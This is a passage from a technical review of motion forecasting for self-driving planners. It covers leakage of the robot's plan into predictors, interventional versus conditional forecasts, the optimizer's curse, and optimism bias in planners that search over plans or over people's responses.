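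They also compared the accuracy of the full 6-second forecasts. The two versions were almost equal when judged by the closest of six sampled trajectories. Supplying the robot's future cut the average error from 1.73 to 1.61 metres with or without the mask. The versions differed more in log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the network gives to what really happened. The original network improved on the unconditioned one by 13.4%, and the masked network by only 4.8%. Converted back from logarithms, the typical probability density at the real path rose by about 28% with the leak and 9% without it. The leak therefore did little to improve the candidate trajectories. It mainly helped the network assign more probability to the right one, as one would expect when the leak runs through the choice of code.

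### Why accuracy rankings favor leakage

Seff and colleagues ran a similar comparison with MotionLM, a network that predicts each road user's motion one "token" at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Each token is one of 169 possible displacements over half a second. A mask normally prevents each prediction from using later tokens. The researchers fixed one vehicle's trajectory, forecast another road user's under three conditions, and scored the forecasts by soft mAP, which rewards assigning a high probability to a trajectory close to the real one.

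| What the network receives of the fixed vehicle's future | Soft mAP | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.3951 | – |
| Each move after it happens | 0.4096 | 3.7% |
| The full trajectory from the start | 0.4274 | 8.2% |

More than half of the gain from exposing the full trajectory disappears when the network receives it step by step. Seff and colleagues say that the better scores came largely from predictions that would make no sense as reactions to the vehicle whose trajectory was fixed. The remaining 3.7% gain reflects the kind of responses a planner needs. In one of their examples, the network predicts that a pedestrian will cross the road when it has no information about a car's future turn, but that the pedestrian will wait when it receives the turn step by step.

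An engineer who chose the network that was most accurate on recordings would pick the leaking version of MotionLM, and would also pick the leaking version of Trajectron++ if accuracy were measured by likelihood. Public rankings have the same problem on a larger scale, because their organizers usually treat the entries as black boxes and can't inspect each one for leaks.

Tang and colleagues therefore propose admitting a network to the ranking only if the Shapley values of the later segments stay below a small threshold. These values depend on which trajectories replace the missing segments, so a fair benchmark would need an agreed way of generating the replacements, such as a standard motion planner.

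A network could pass this test by ignoring the robot. This is a real possibility, since *You Mostly Walk Alone* found that existing forecasters made no use of interactions between people when trained on popular datasets, contrary to their developers' claims. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes a test that would detect this, using a network that forecasts labelled images of the road from the car's speed and turning rate. The test keeps the past unchanged but replaces the car's future actions with those from another drive, a full stop, straight driving or the average action. If the forecast hardly changes, the network isn't using the action. A sound predictor should pass both tests, which means that changing a robot's move should change the forecast after that move but not before it.

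### Overwriting the robot's moves

A network that generates everyone's motion step by step doesn't need a separate input for the plan. Several recent planners use such a network, SMART, which predicts motion tokens much as MotionLM does. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a version retrained on nuPlan with a vocabulary of 1,024 motion tokens.

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) puts SMART inside a planner without retraining. The planner generates five candidate plans, called anchors, and translates each into half-second tokens. At every step, SMART draws a token for each road user, including the robot. The planner replaces the robot's token with the anchor's and updates the scene before the next step. The other road users in the forecast therefore respond to the plan only as it unfolds. INTERACT then uses each forecast to adjust its anchor, within a limit.

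Distelzweig and colleagues say that overwriting the tokens amounts to "exact conditioning" on the anchor. In the usual sense of conditional probability this is wrong. SMART's probability for a whole scene is the product derived earlier, with factors for the people's moves and factors for the robot's. Overwriting replaces each of the robot's factors with 1 for the planned move and 0 for any other. The probability that a run produces the human motion h is then

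∏ₜ p(hₜ | pastₜ) = p(h | do(r)),

which is the interventional distribution. To get p(h | r) instead, the planner would have to weight each run by the probability that SMART would have chosen all the planned moves itself. At the junction, that weighting would turn the correct 30% back into the misleading 89%. INTERACT does no weighting, so its forecasts are the ones a planner needs, whatever the name.

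Some older planners produced the same result by accident. Tang and colleagues point out that the planners' designers wanted the conditional distribution, but forced the robot's actions as an approximation because the exact calculation required too much computation. The exact calculation would have made the forecasts worse for planning.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* also uses SMART. The product that defines its forecast uses only the robot's states from earlier steps, so it doesn't leak the robot's future. In *World Models as Adversaries*, the robot's tokens come from a planner that responds to the traffic, not from a fixed plan. The same argument applies, because the planner's choices again replace the logged driver's. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, also uses the step-by-step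 product, for eight road users at a time, and mentions conditional prediction as one possible use.

The main drawback of step-by-step decoding is speed. *SceneMotion* (2024) notes that it can respect the order of events but takes a long time to run. SMART needs 17.2 milliseconds per step in INTERACT, or about 170 milliseconds for a ten-step forecast, though the planner can process all its anchors in parallel. *DTPP* (2023) avoids this delay by forecasting responses to a whole tree of candidate plans in one pass. A mask hides later steps in the same branch, and all other branches, from each forecast step. A network with such a mask can therefore safely take in a full plan. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also defines its task with the robot's motion over the whole horizon as an input, which allows either a leaking or a non-leaking network.

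Conditioning still helps after the leak is removed. On interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios, INTERACT scored 89.07 out of 100. With SMART's unconditioned forecasts, it scored 4.36 points lower, mainly because the car made less progress. On a set of difficult but more general nuPlan scenes, the two kinds of forecast did equally well.

### Causal consistency

*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) arrives at the same restriction by starting from the planner. The planner divides the future into stages and chooses a policy rather than a single trajectory. One such policy is "edge forward, then go if the other car holds back and brake if it doesn't". The candidate plans form a tree, in which several plans share a first stage and then branch.

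For this to work, the forecasts must be causally consistent, meaning that two plans identical up to some stage must have identical forecasts up to that stage. Chen and colleagues note that a network violates this condition if it encodes the robot's trajectory as a whole.

At the junction, the robot could watch for the first second and enter only if the human slows. With a consistent forecast, the human slows with probability 0.3, so this policy has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, compared with 5 for always waiting and 70.3 for entering regardless. A leaking forecast can't be used to evaluate the policy, because it gives an 89% chance of slowing under the plan that enters and a 96% chance of keeping going under the plan that waits. These are opposite events in the same first second, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, not 185%. A planner that treats the figures as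 effects of its plans will choose plans as if deciding to enter later could make the human slow down.

According to Chen and colleagues, generating the forecast stage by stage with a deterministic network is enough. If the network samples randomly, the planner has to reuse the same random seeds, because otherwise two plans with the same opening could get different forecasts by chance.

The definition compares plans only at the boundaries between stages, so within a stage, information about the robot's later motion can still leak into the forecast. Chen and colleagues used only two stages. For one of their three networks, they made the forecasts depend on the robot's plan by removing a mask that had hidden the robot's future. Each stage of that network's forecast can presumably use robot motion from later in the same stage. Shorter stages reduce this leakage, and stages of one time step eliminate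 it.

### Is there a case for using later motion?

*RetroMotion* (2025) deliberately lets later points in a forecast influence earlier ones, and calls this "retrocausal". The network first forecasts each road user's trajectory separately. It then re-encodes these trajectories and combines them into joint forecasts for pairs of road users, so a late point in one car's provisional trajectory can change an early point in another car's final trajectory.

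The paper gives three reasons for this. First, the initial round of forecasts can be cruder because the second corrects it. Second, the results are accurate. On Waymo's interactive validation data, the joint forecasts scored 0.244 in mean average precision, against 0.180 for the separate forecasts scored as if they were joint. This difference measures the benefit of the whole second round, not of the backward flow alone. Third, an operator can steer the forecast by editing the provisional trajectories. Replacing the last second of these trajectories with what actually happened cut the final position error by 12%. When the researchers inserted a crude left turn without regard to the road or other traffic, the network adapted it, and the share of trajectories that stayed on the road rose from 64% to 85%.

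These three reasons are good ones for a network that forecasts traffic nobody is interfering with. People have destinations, so a driver who will turn left in five seconds may already be slowing down, and knowing about the turn helps explain the slowing. But none of these reasons concerns how people would react to a robot's plan, and the paper leaves the connection to motion planning for future work. If a planner inserted a candidate plan as one of the provisional trajectories, the robot's later moves could change the predicted earlier moves of other drivers.

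*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* cites people's "uncertain anticipation" of the robot as its reason for conditioning on the plan. Drivers do often make room before a merge begins, but they can anticipate only from what they have already observed, such as an indicator light or a drift towards the lane marking. A step-by-step network can use the same cues if the recordings contain them, so anticipation alone does not require conditioning on the plan. If the indicator is missing from the data, the logged driver's later trajectory can partly stand in for it, but that trajectory also carries misleading evidence that a gap had opened, so recording the indicator is better. A robot that transmits its plan to nearby cars would be an exception, since the other drivers would then know part of its future. The message would be an event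 in the history, and the network would need training data that included such messages.

### Hidden causes and unfamiliar plans

Preventing a predictor from seeing the robot's future doesn't correct for hidden causes such as the missed nod. Seff and colleagues accordingly claim only that respecting the order of events removes some spurious correlations, not that MotionLM models cause and effect.

Step-by-step forecasts also depend more on rare data. Only 35 of the 1,000 junction recordings show the side-road driver pulling out in front of a human who kept going. That situation makes up 11% of the futures in which the robot enters under the leaking forecast but 70% under the interventional one, so most of the interventional answer depends on what the network learned from those 35 recordings. If the logged drivers had pulled out like this a tenth as often, there would be only three or four such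 recordings.

Ordinary recordings can't fill this gap, so Chen and colleagues added random disturbances to the logged driver's trajectory and kept the other drivers' real motion as the training target, "for the lack of a better choice". They also penalized the network whenever a forecast driver collided with the robot's disturbed path. That penalty keeps forecasts plausible for small disturbances, but it also trains the network to predict that people will keep out of the robot's way, the same assumption that makes a planner over-optimistic. In their simulations, conditioning on the robot's plan reduced the share of time spent in collision for two of the three networks and raised it from 0.63% to 1.00% for the third.

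Tang and colleagues regard the absence of leakage as only the basic requirement. Because a planner can submit any plan, they recommend adding a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner can't exploit unsupported forecasts.

Planners can still cause collisions when their forecasts are conditioned on the robot's motion. In simulated on-ramp merges, Mustafa and colleagues compared their SMART planner, which uses the step-by-step product, with three simpler planners that used the same network and also conditioned its forecasts on the robot's motion. One used only the most probable forecast for each driver, another kept the forecast probabilities fixed over time, and the third conditioned only on the plan from its previous calculation. These planners collided in 20%, 15% and 25% of runs respectively, in 20 runs each, because they overestimated how often the approaching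 driver would yield. SMART had no collisions, although 20 runs without one are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

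## How searching over plans picks out the predictor's errors

Suppose engineers have removed the leak and recorded every nod, and the predictor's remaining errors in estimating the chance that people give way cancel out over many scenes and plans. A planner that uses this predictor will still be over-optimistic, because it carries out the plan with the lowest forecast cost. A plan can have the lowest forecast cost because it is good or because the predictor erred in its favor.

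### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by measures such as expected net present value. Their simplest example carries over to a planner. Suppose that N plans all have the same true cost c, and that the forecast cost of each is c plus an error. The errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each forecast on its own is unbiased. But the planner picks the lowest of the N forecasts, which on average lies below c by s times

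m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The integral gives the average of the largest of N draws, since φ(x) covers the draw that lands on x and Φ(x)^(N−1) the chance that all the others fall below it. By symmetry, the smallest draw lies equally far below zero. The true cost is still c, so the planner underestimates the cost of its chosen plan by m(N) × s on average.

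| Number of equally good plans | Average underestimate of the chosen plan's cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 10,000 | 3.9s |

The figures for 10 and 100 plans are half the expected gaps between the largest and smallest draws given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives the figure for 10,000, as well as 2.25 for 50 draws and 4.86 for a million. The curse grows quickly over the first few plans and slowly as more are added.

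Even if every forecast is unbiased, the forecast for the chosen plan is too low on average, unless the same plan comes out lowest every time. The lowest forecast is never higher than the best plan's forecast, so its average can't exceed the best plan's true cost, and the chosen plan's true cost can't be lower than the best plan's. This result doesn't depend on ties or on the normal distribution.

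The effect shrinks when some plans are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives the average overrating for three options with evenly spaced true values. It is 0.54s if neighboring options differ by s, 0.21s if they differ by 2s, and 0.07s if they differ by 3s. (A simulation error had made the first two figures 0.22s and 0.05s in the original paper.) But a driving planner often faces near-ties, since merging into a gap at 9 m/s scores about the same as merging at 10 m/s.

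But similar plans also tend to share their errors. If a network wrongly forecasts that the driver behind will yield to a merge at 9 m/s, it will probably forecast the same at 10 m/s. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014) proved in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* that when all true values are equal and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overrating is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Each error can be split into a shared part and an individual part. The shared part moves every forecast up or down together, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen, and it averages out over many scenes. Only the individual part, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), affects the choice. With a correlation of 0.9, the average overrating of the plan chosen from 100 falls from 2.5s to 0.8s.

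In traffic, the correlation between errors is unlikely to be the same for every pair of plans. Merging plans share errors that waiting plans don't have. In the extreme case where all the merging plans share one error and all the waiting plans share another, the planner is in effect choosing between two options. The overrating is then 0.56s however many plans it considers, much less than with many independent errors. But comparing the merging plans with one another won't reveal an error they all share.

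### Why the favorable error is usually a forecast of yielding

A planner can calculate most of a plan's penalty from the plan itself with little error, including the parts for speed, acceleration, jerk and position in the lane. The exception is the risk of collision, which depends on other people and carries the largest penalty. In the merging example, where the penalty for a merge is 1 if the driver behind yields and 100 if not, an error of 10 percentage points in the chance of yielding changes the expected penalty by 9.9, about twice the penalty of 5 for waiting. A network can also make a plan look better than it is by wrongly forecasting that a car ahead will turn off or speed up, but in a dense lane a merge mostly depends on another driver making room.

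Suppose the car considers ten ways of merging, and the true probability that the driver behind would refuse to yield is 20% for each. For each plan, the network forecasts a 2% chance of refusal with probability 1/4 and a 26% chance with probability 3/4. The average forecast is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 26% = 20%, so the network is unbiased. A plan looks worse than waiting if its forecast is 26%, and better if it is 2%.

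With one merging plan, the car merges in 25% of such scenes. With ten plans and independent errors, it merges whenever at least one of the ten forecasts is 2%, which happens in 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% of scenes. Each time it merges, the forecast penalty is 2.98 and the true penalty is 20.8. If all ten forecasts shared the same error, the car would merge in 25% of scenes, as it does with one plan.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst treats each estimate as noisy evidence and moves it towards what is typical for options of that kind. If true costs vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation s, the corrected forecast is

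μ + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (forecast − μ).

When τ equals s, the correction moves each forecast halfway to the average. It preserves the order of plans that share the same μ, τ and s, but changes how they compare with a plan whose cost the planner already knows well, such as waiting. In the example above, the forecasts of 2% and 26% give no information about the true risk, so the corrected forecast is always 20% and the car waits.

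To apply the correction, an engineer has to know how large the errors are for the plans a planner submits. Recordings mostly give the errors for plans that drivers chose, so a good score on recordings is not enough. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, designing the simulation so that no method could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. A standard method, which used predictive models both to optimize the assignment and to evaluate the result, gave an estimated gain of about 60%.

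They also proved that the false gain can persist when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on held-out data, and even when a second model, trained on separate data, is used to evaluate the decisions. Learning methods pull their estimates towards a default where data are scarce, so both models can make the same mistake about the same rare decision. Similarly, a planner that rechecked its chosen plan with a second network would catch errors due to chance but could miss those that both networks make because they had too few examples.

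### From a fixed list to continuous search

The planner from Huang's group chooses among 10 to 30 plans generated from ordinary speeds and lane positions, so an error can only help a plan on that list. A continuous optimizer instead changes the acceleration and steering a little, keeps the changes that lower the forecast cost, and repeats, which can lead it to plans that no driver in the training data followed. The predictor's errors are usually larger for such plans, so s grows during the search, whereas the table above holds it constant.

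In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on a simulated chemical reactor. They trained a network on data from a conventional controller, then used it to optimize the settings of three valves to raise output from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The optimized plan switched the valves abruptly. When they ran the plan, the reactor behaved very differently from the forecast and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kPa.

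In simulated robots, the outcome depended on the number of controls and on the optimizer. Balancing a pole on a cart, which takes few controls, caused no trouble. On a running robot with more joints, an efficient gradient-based optimizer failed completely. The cross-entropy method (CEM) did better. It draws many random action sequences, keeps those with the best forecasts, draws new ones around them, and repeats. Boney and colleagues then added a penalty for trajectories unlike those in the training data. With this penalty, the gradient-based optimizer worked, and the average reward under CEM rose from about 11,000 to 13,000, although individual runs varied by about 3,000. They also found that recalculating the plan frequently made the exploitation worse, because each calculation started from the previous solution and so continued the same search.

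More search can make a plan worse even as its predicted outcome improves. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using published world models that predict future camera views in an encoded form. In one task, where a robot has to get through a door between two rooms, CEM tried 300 action sequences per round, and the researchers tested the plan it had after each round. The plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, though the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the search was choosing between candidates mostly on model error.

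Restricting each action to the range in the training data raised the 39% to 52%. The same restriction did not help in a task with a robot arm, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. These plans also could not be identified by their predicted costs, which were about as low as those of successful plans. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in some earlier round, and the other six failed 8% or fewer. The worst results came from the door task, where Tian and colleagues traced the failures to wrong position labels in the training data. After they retrained the model on corrected labels, success rose to 82%.

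These tasks show what continuous search can do to a learned model, but none of them involves people, so they don't show how often it happens in traffic. The repairs may not carry over to driving either. Tian and colleagues use a small network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted states, and they penalize plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 76%. But a driving planner usually calculates its own car's motion from a formula. The doubtful part of its forecast is how other people will move, which this check doesn't examine.

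*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes running the optimized plans and training the model further on the results. For a car, this would mean testing merges on real drivers because the forecasts for those merges are suspect.

### INTERACT: five forecasts for 1,200 plans

INTERACT, the planner that overwrites SMART's tokens with those of a candidate plan, combines a short list with continuous search. It first generates paths along the route and into neighboring lanes, each at five target speeds, and selects five that lie far apart as its anchors. SMART then forecasts one future for each anchor. CEM refines every anchor in 10 rounds of 24 candidates, keeping the best six each time. The planner therefore scores 1,200 candidates against only five forecasts, which saves a great deal of time because SMART is slow.

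For anchor i, the refinement looks for the controls u that maximize

Jᵢ(u) = S( BM(u), Ŷᵢ ) − λ × (1/T) Σₜ ‖ (xₜ, yₜ) − (xₜⁱ, yₜⁱ) ‖.

Here u is a sequence of accelerations and steering rates, BM(u) is the trajectory they produce under a simple formula for a car's motion, and Ŷᵢ is the forecast of everyone else's motion given anchor i. S scores the trajectory and forecast together for safety, progress and comfort. The last term penalises the average distance in metres between the refined plan and the anchor over T = 40 steps, or four seconds. Its weight is λ, which Distelzweig and colleagues normally set to 0.1. The planner then compares the five refined plans by S alone and carries out the best.

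The forecast Ŷᵢ stays fixed while CEM changes the plan u. Suppose an anchor moves into the next lane after one second, and SMART correctly forecasts that the driver behind will then slow down. CEM can find a candidate that first gains ground in the old lane and changes lanes a second later, into the gap that the driver has supposedly opened. But under that plan, nothing has happened to make the driver slow down, so the forecast is wrong.

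In the experiments with reactors and world models, the search ran the model again for every candidate and exploited errors in its predictions. INTERACT's search, by contrast, could go wrong even with a perfect predictor, because it changes the plan without predicting how people would respond to the new version.

The distance penalty limits this drift. Distelzweig and colleagues tested it at different strengths on Test14-hard, which consists of the nuPlan scenes where PDM-Closed scored worst, and on interPlan's lane changes. Removing the penalty raised progress on Test14-hard by 4.0 points but lowered time-to-collision compliance by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 points on the lane changes. The lane-change set has only 30 scenarios, so 6.7 points is two scenarios. Test14-hard has up to 280, so its 6.3-point drop is about 17 scenarios and is much stronger evidence. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced progress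 on Test14-hard by 2.5 points and made the car no safer.

The default setting doesn't remove the effect entirely. When Distelzweig and colleagues used the anchors without refining them, time-to-collision compliance on Test14-hard was 2.9 points higher and progress was 7.4 points lower. Even with the penalty in place, then, refinement seems to increase progress on Test14-hard partly at the expense of safety. On the lane changes, compliance was 3.3 points lower without refinement, but that is a single scenario.

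INTERACT also sets λ to zero for any anchor that would lead to a collision under its own forecast. The search has to move away from such an anchor to find a usable plan. But the forecast still predicts people's responses to the colliding plan, so the refined plan may drift furthest from the one its forecast assumes in some of the most dangerous scenes.

### More anchors, more collisions

Going from one anchor to five improved the scores considerably, mainly because the car made more progress. Adding more made no difference on the lane changes. On Test14-hard, it raised progress slightly but caused more at-fault collisions, and the overall score fell. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that the additional anchors are mostly riskier maneuvers. The optimizer's curse would produce the same result, since every new anchor brings a new forecast that may wrongly make that anchor look better. Varying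 the number of anchors doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

The curse could be strong here because INTERACT draws only one future per anchor. Suppose that three of the five anchors merge, that the driver behind would yield to each with a probability of 50%, and that SMART predicts this probability perfectly. If the draws are independent, at least one of the three shows the driver yielding in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of calculations. The planner then scores that merge as if the driver were certain to yield. A single draw gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of a plan's expected cost, and a car that waits and recalculates gets new draws each time.

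*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* describes a planner that runs SMART on every plan it samples and draws several futures for each, which avoids both the fixed forecast and the single draw. The planner then blends the plans, weighting each in proportion to exp(−cost/β), where β is a constant. If the errors are independent and normal and there are many plans, the weighted average of the forecast costs is too low by about s²/β. A larger β therefore reduces the optimism, but it also makes the weights of good and bad plans more similar. The blended plan is new, so the planner has no forecast for it.

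### Do people respond to a plan's intent or its details?

Distelzweig and colleagues justify the fixed forecast by assuming that people respond mainly to the intent of a trajectory, such as merging ahead of them, and much less to its exact course. If so, all plans close to an anchor would get nearly the same response. They did not measure this. An easy partial test would be to run SMART again on each refined plan and count how often a driver predicted to yield to the anchor is no longer predicted to yield. This would show whether the network's forecasts depend on a plan's exact course, but not whether people's behavior does.

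The good closed-loop scores are weak evidence for the assumption. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuPlan's reactive cars allow only limited interaction. The intelligent driver model, which controls them, uses speeds and gaps but doesn't represent intent. If a merging car leaves the car behind it a gap of 6 metres instead of 12, the braking term (d/s)² quadruples. interPlan's assertive cars react only once the merge is complete, so they react a second later if it finishes a second later. In these tests, the cars respond only to details like these. INTERACT's results suggest that small changes to a plan usually have small effects on such cars, but they can't show how people read a driver's intentions.

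Evidence about how people behave partly contradicts this. The pedestrians that Lee's group observed relied mostly on a vehicle's speed, distance and braking. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* describes how a human driver inches forward during a merge to find out whether others will yield. Others can respond differently to a driver who inches forward than to one who holds still, even if both intend to merge and their positions differ by only a metre or two.

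The assumption is most reasonable when the other driver's choice is clear. A driver 60 metres back, for example, will make room whether the merge is early or slightly later. The assumption is least reasonable when the driver could go either way, because half a second or a metre can then decide who goes first. A forecast that depends on the plan is also most useful in these encounters.

Distance in metres is also only a rough measure of how different two plans look to other people. With λ at 0.1 and a speed of 10 m/s, starting half a second later puts the car 5 metres behind its anchor and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Drifting a metre towards the lane marking incurs only 0.1, yet a driver in the next lane may react more strongly to the drift.

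Distelzweig and colleagues suggest as future work that the permitted distance should depend on how sensitive the forecast is to changes in the robot's plan. The planner would then stay close to its anchor where a small change might make a person refuse to yield. However, this relies on a sensitivity estimate that comes from the network itself. If the network has learned to ignore the robot's motion, its forecasts would appear insensitive everywhere, and the planner would allow the largest departures from the anchor where the forecasts are least trustworthy.

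## When the planner also chooses how people respond

The planners in the previous section searched over the robot's plans and took people's responses from a model. Some planners search over the responses as well, and keep the combination of plan and response with the lowest penalty. In the merging example, waiting has a penalty of 5, and merging has a penalty of 1 if the driver behind yields and 100 if not. Such a planner chooses "the car merges and the driver yields" whether the driver would yield 80% of the time or 8%, even though the car can't make the driver yield.

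If C(r, h) is the cost of plan r when people respond with h, a planner can score r in three ways:

- by the best response, min over h of C(r, h);
- by the average response, E[ C(r, h) ], with h drawn from p(h | do(r));
- by the worst plausible response, max over h in H(r) of C(r, h), where H(r) contains every response that the model treats as plausible.

In papers that maximize a reward instead of minimizing a cost, max denotes the best response and min the worst. In the merge, a planner that uses the best response goes ahead unless the driver is certain to refuse. One that uses the average goes ahead if the chance of refusal is below about 4%. One that uses the worst plausible response waits if refusal is plausible.

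"Best" here means best for the robot, whereas a "best response" in game theory is the action that is best for the person responding. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes planners that use the game-theory meaning. They assume that a person maximizes their own reward, and they plan around the result. They can be wrong about what a driver wants, but they don't let the robot choose the driver's action.

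### Optimism in offline reinforcement learning

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave an early and clear account of the error in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed set of recordings. Two popular methods treat states, actions and rewards as one sequence, much like text. Trajectory Transformer generates many continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted return (the sum of future rewards). Decision Transformer takes a target return as an input and outputs the action that most likely precedes it in the recordings.

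Their example has five states: a start and four possible outcomes. Each of two actions leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability.

| | Possible returns | Best | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First action | 10 or −10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Second action | 6 or 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Trajectory Transformer finds the continuation that returns 10 and takes the first action, although the second is better both on average and in the worst case. Decision Transformer makes the same choice if the engineer sets the target to the highest return in the data, as its developers did. Only the first action returned 10, so the probability of that action given a return of 10 is 1, and would be even if it returned 10 once in a thousand tries. The junction recordings were misleading in the same way.

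The average and the worst case lead to the same choice in this example, but they don't always. If the first action returned 10 nine times out of ten, its average would be 8. A planner that uses the average would then take it, but one that uses the worst case still would not.

To treat actions and outcomes differently, a planner has to model them separately. Villaflor and colleagues trained one network for the robot car's behavior and another for its surroundings. Each takes a code of up to four binary digits, which stays fixed throughout a forecast. One code might stand for following closely, and the other for an oncoming car turning across the road. With 16 codes for each network, the planner generates at most 256 futures. It then picks the behavior i in

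max over i of min over j of Rᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢⱼ is the predicted return when the surroundings follow code j.

The first test used a simulated car following another. In half the runs the lead car brakes at the last possible moment to stop before the 70-metre mark, and in the other half it speeds away. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

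| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer, highest return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Max-min planner | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller used to collect the data | 78.6 | 100% |

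Decision Transformer with the highest target crashed every time the lead car braked. Trajectory Transformer didn't crash with its default search, which discards improbable continuations and so keeps its driving close to that of the recorded controllers. It began to crash when the researchers loosened that filter. The test isolates the mistake of planning as though an outside event were one of the robot's choices. It doesn't measure how people respond to a robot, because the lead car doesn't react to the follower.

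The results were less clear-cut on NoCrash, a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA, where the cars drove through dense traffic in a town absent from the training data. The max-min planner completed 96.3% of its runs, compared with 92.0% for Decision Transformer with the highest target and 89.0% for Trajectory Transformer. But a network that copied the recorded driving completed 95.3%, and Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target completed 96.0%. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that estimates the value of each action without searching over futures, completed the most runs, 99.0%, and drove faster than the max-min planner, at 2.84 metres per second against 2.71. On a harder CARLA benchmark with lane changes, Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7 collisions per kilometre and the max-min planner had 1.9, a difference well within the variation between training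 runs.

Villaflor and colleagues showed that the error exists and that separating the two models removes it, but they did not show that worst-case search is the best remedy. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) later found that Decision Transformer was the weakest of the sequence models in its driving tests and again did worse than IQL. The paper attributed this to the uncertainty of the return that Decision Transformer is conditioned on.

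### Planning everyone's motion together

Planners for self-driving cars had reached the same problem from another direction. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) chooses the robot's actions r and the human driver's actions h together, to maximize

α R_robot(r, h) + (1 − α) R_human(r, h),

where α is a "selfishness factor" between 0 and 1. The robot doesn't control the human's car, so the paper treats the optimal h as a prediction. In effect, the planner predicts that the driver will help to maximize a total that includes the robot's convenience. Distelzweig and colleagues describe such joint approaches as optimizing everybody's trajectories for a shared objective. *Driving is a Game* warns that these methods often assume central control or full compliance, which can make the robot overconfident.

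Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, set a price on compliance. Their planner, IJP, runs a forecasting network once, without the robot's plan. An optimizer then adjusts the trajectories of the robot and up to six nearby road users together. It minimizes

ηₑ × (robot's departure from its route + its acceleration and jerk) + ηₒ × (others' departure from their forecasts + their acceleration and jerk),

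subject to constraints that keep the vehicles apart. Chen and colleagues call unlimited control over other people "obviously naive", and the second bracket is their remedy. The adjusted trajectories of the other road users serve as the plan-conditioned prediction. In one of their examples, the robot changes lanes and the optimizer has the car behind swerve into another lane to avoid it.

Suppose that merging carries a penalty of 1 for the robot and 3 for the driver behind, who has to brake, while waiting carries a penalty of 5 for the robot and none for the driver. With both weights at 1, the total penalty for merging is 4, so IJP merges. If an engineer doubles ηₒ, the weight on the driver's penalty, the total for merging rises to 7 and IJP waits. The calculation doesn't include the probability that the driver would actually brake. The weights determine how pushy the robot is, and Chen and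 colleagues tuned them by hand.

Basing the penalty for each response on its probability would not be enough. An engineer could set the penalty to −ln p, where p is the probability of the response, so that less likely responses get larger penalties. If the driver yields with a probability of only 5%, the penalty is 3.0, and the total for merging is 1 + 3.0 = 4.0. The planner still merges, even though the driver would refuse 95% of the time, because it adds the penalty once and then assumes the driver will yield. An average over the driver's possible responses would include the cases in which the driver refuses.

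IJP also chooses among forecasts. Its network supplies four possible futures, and the planner keeps the solution with the lowest objective value. It ignores the futures' estimated probabilities, which Chen and colleagues found were usually poor.

Even so, IJP did well in 50 simulated nuPlan scenes from Boston.

| Planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
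| IJP | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Same optimizer, fixed forecasts | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Sampled plans with plan-conditioned forecasts | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

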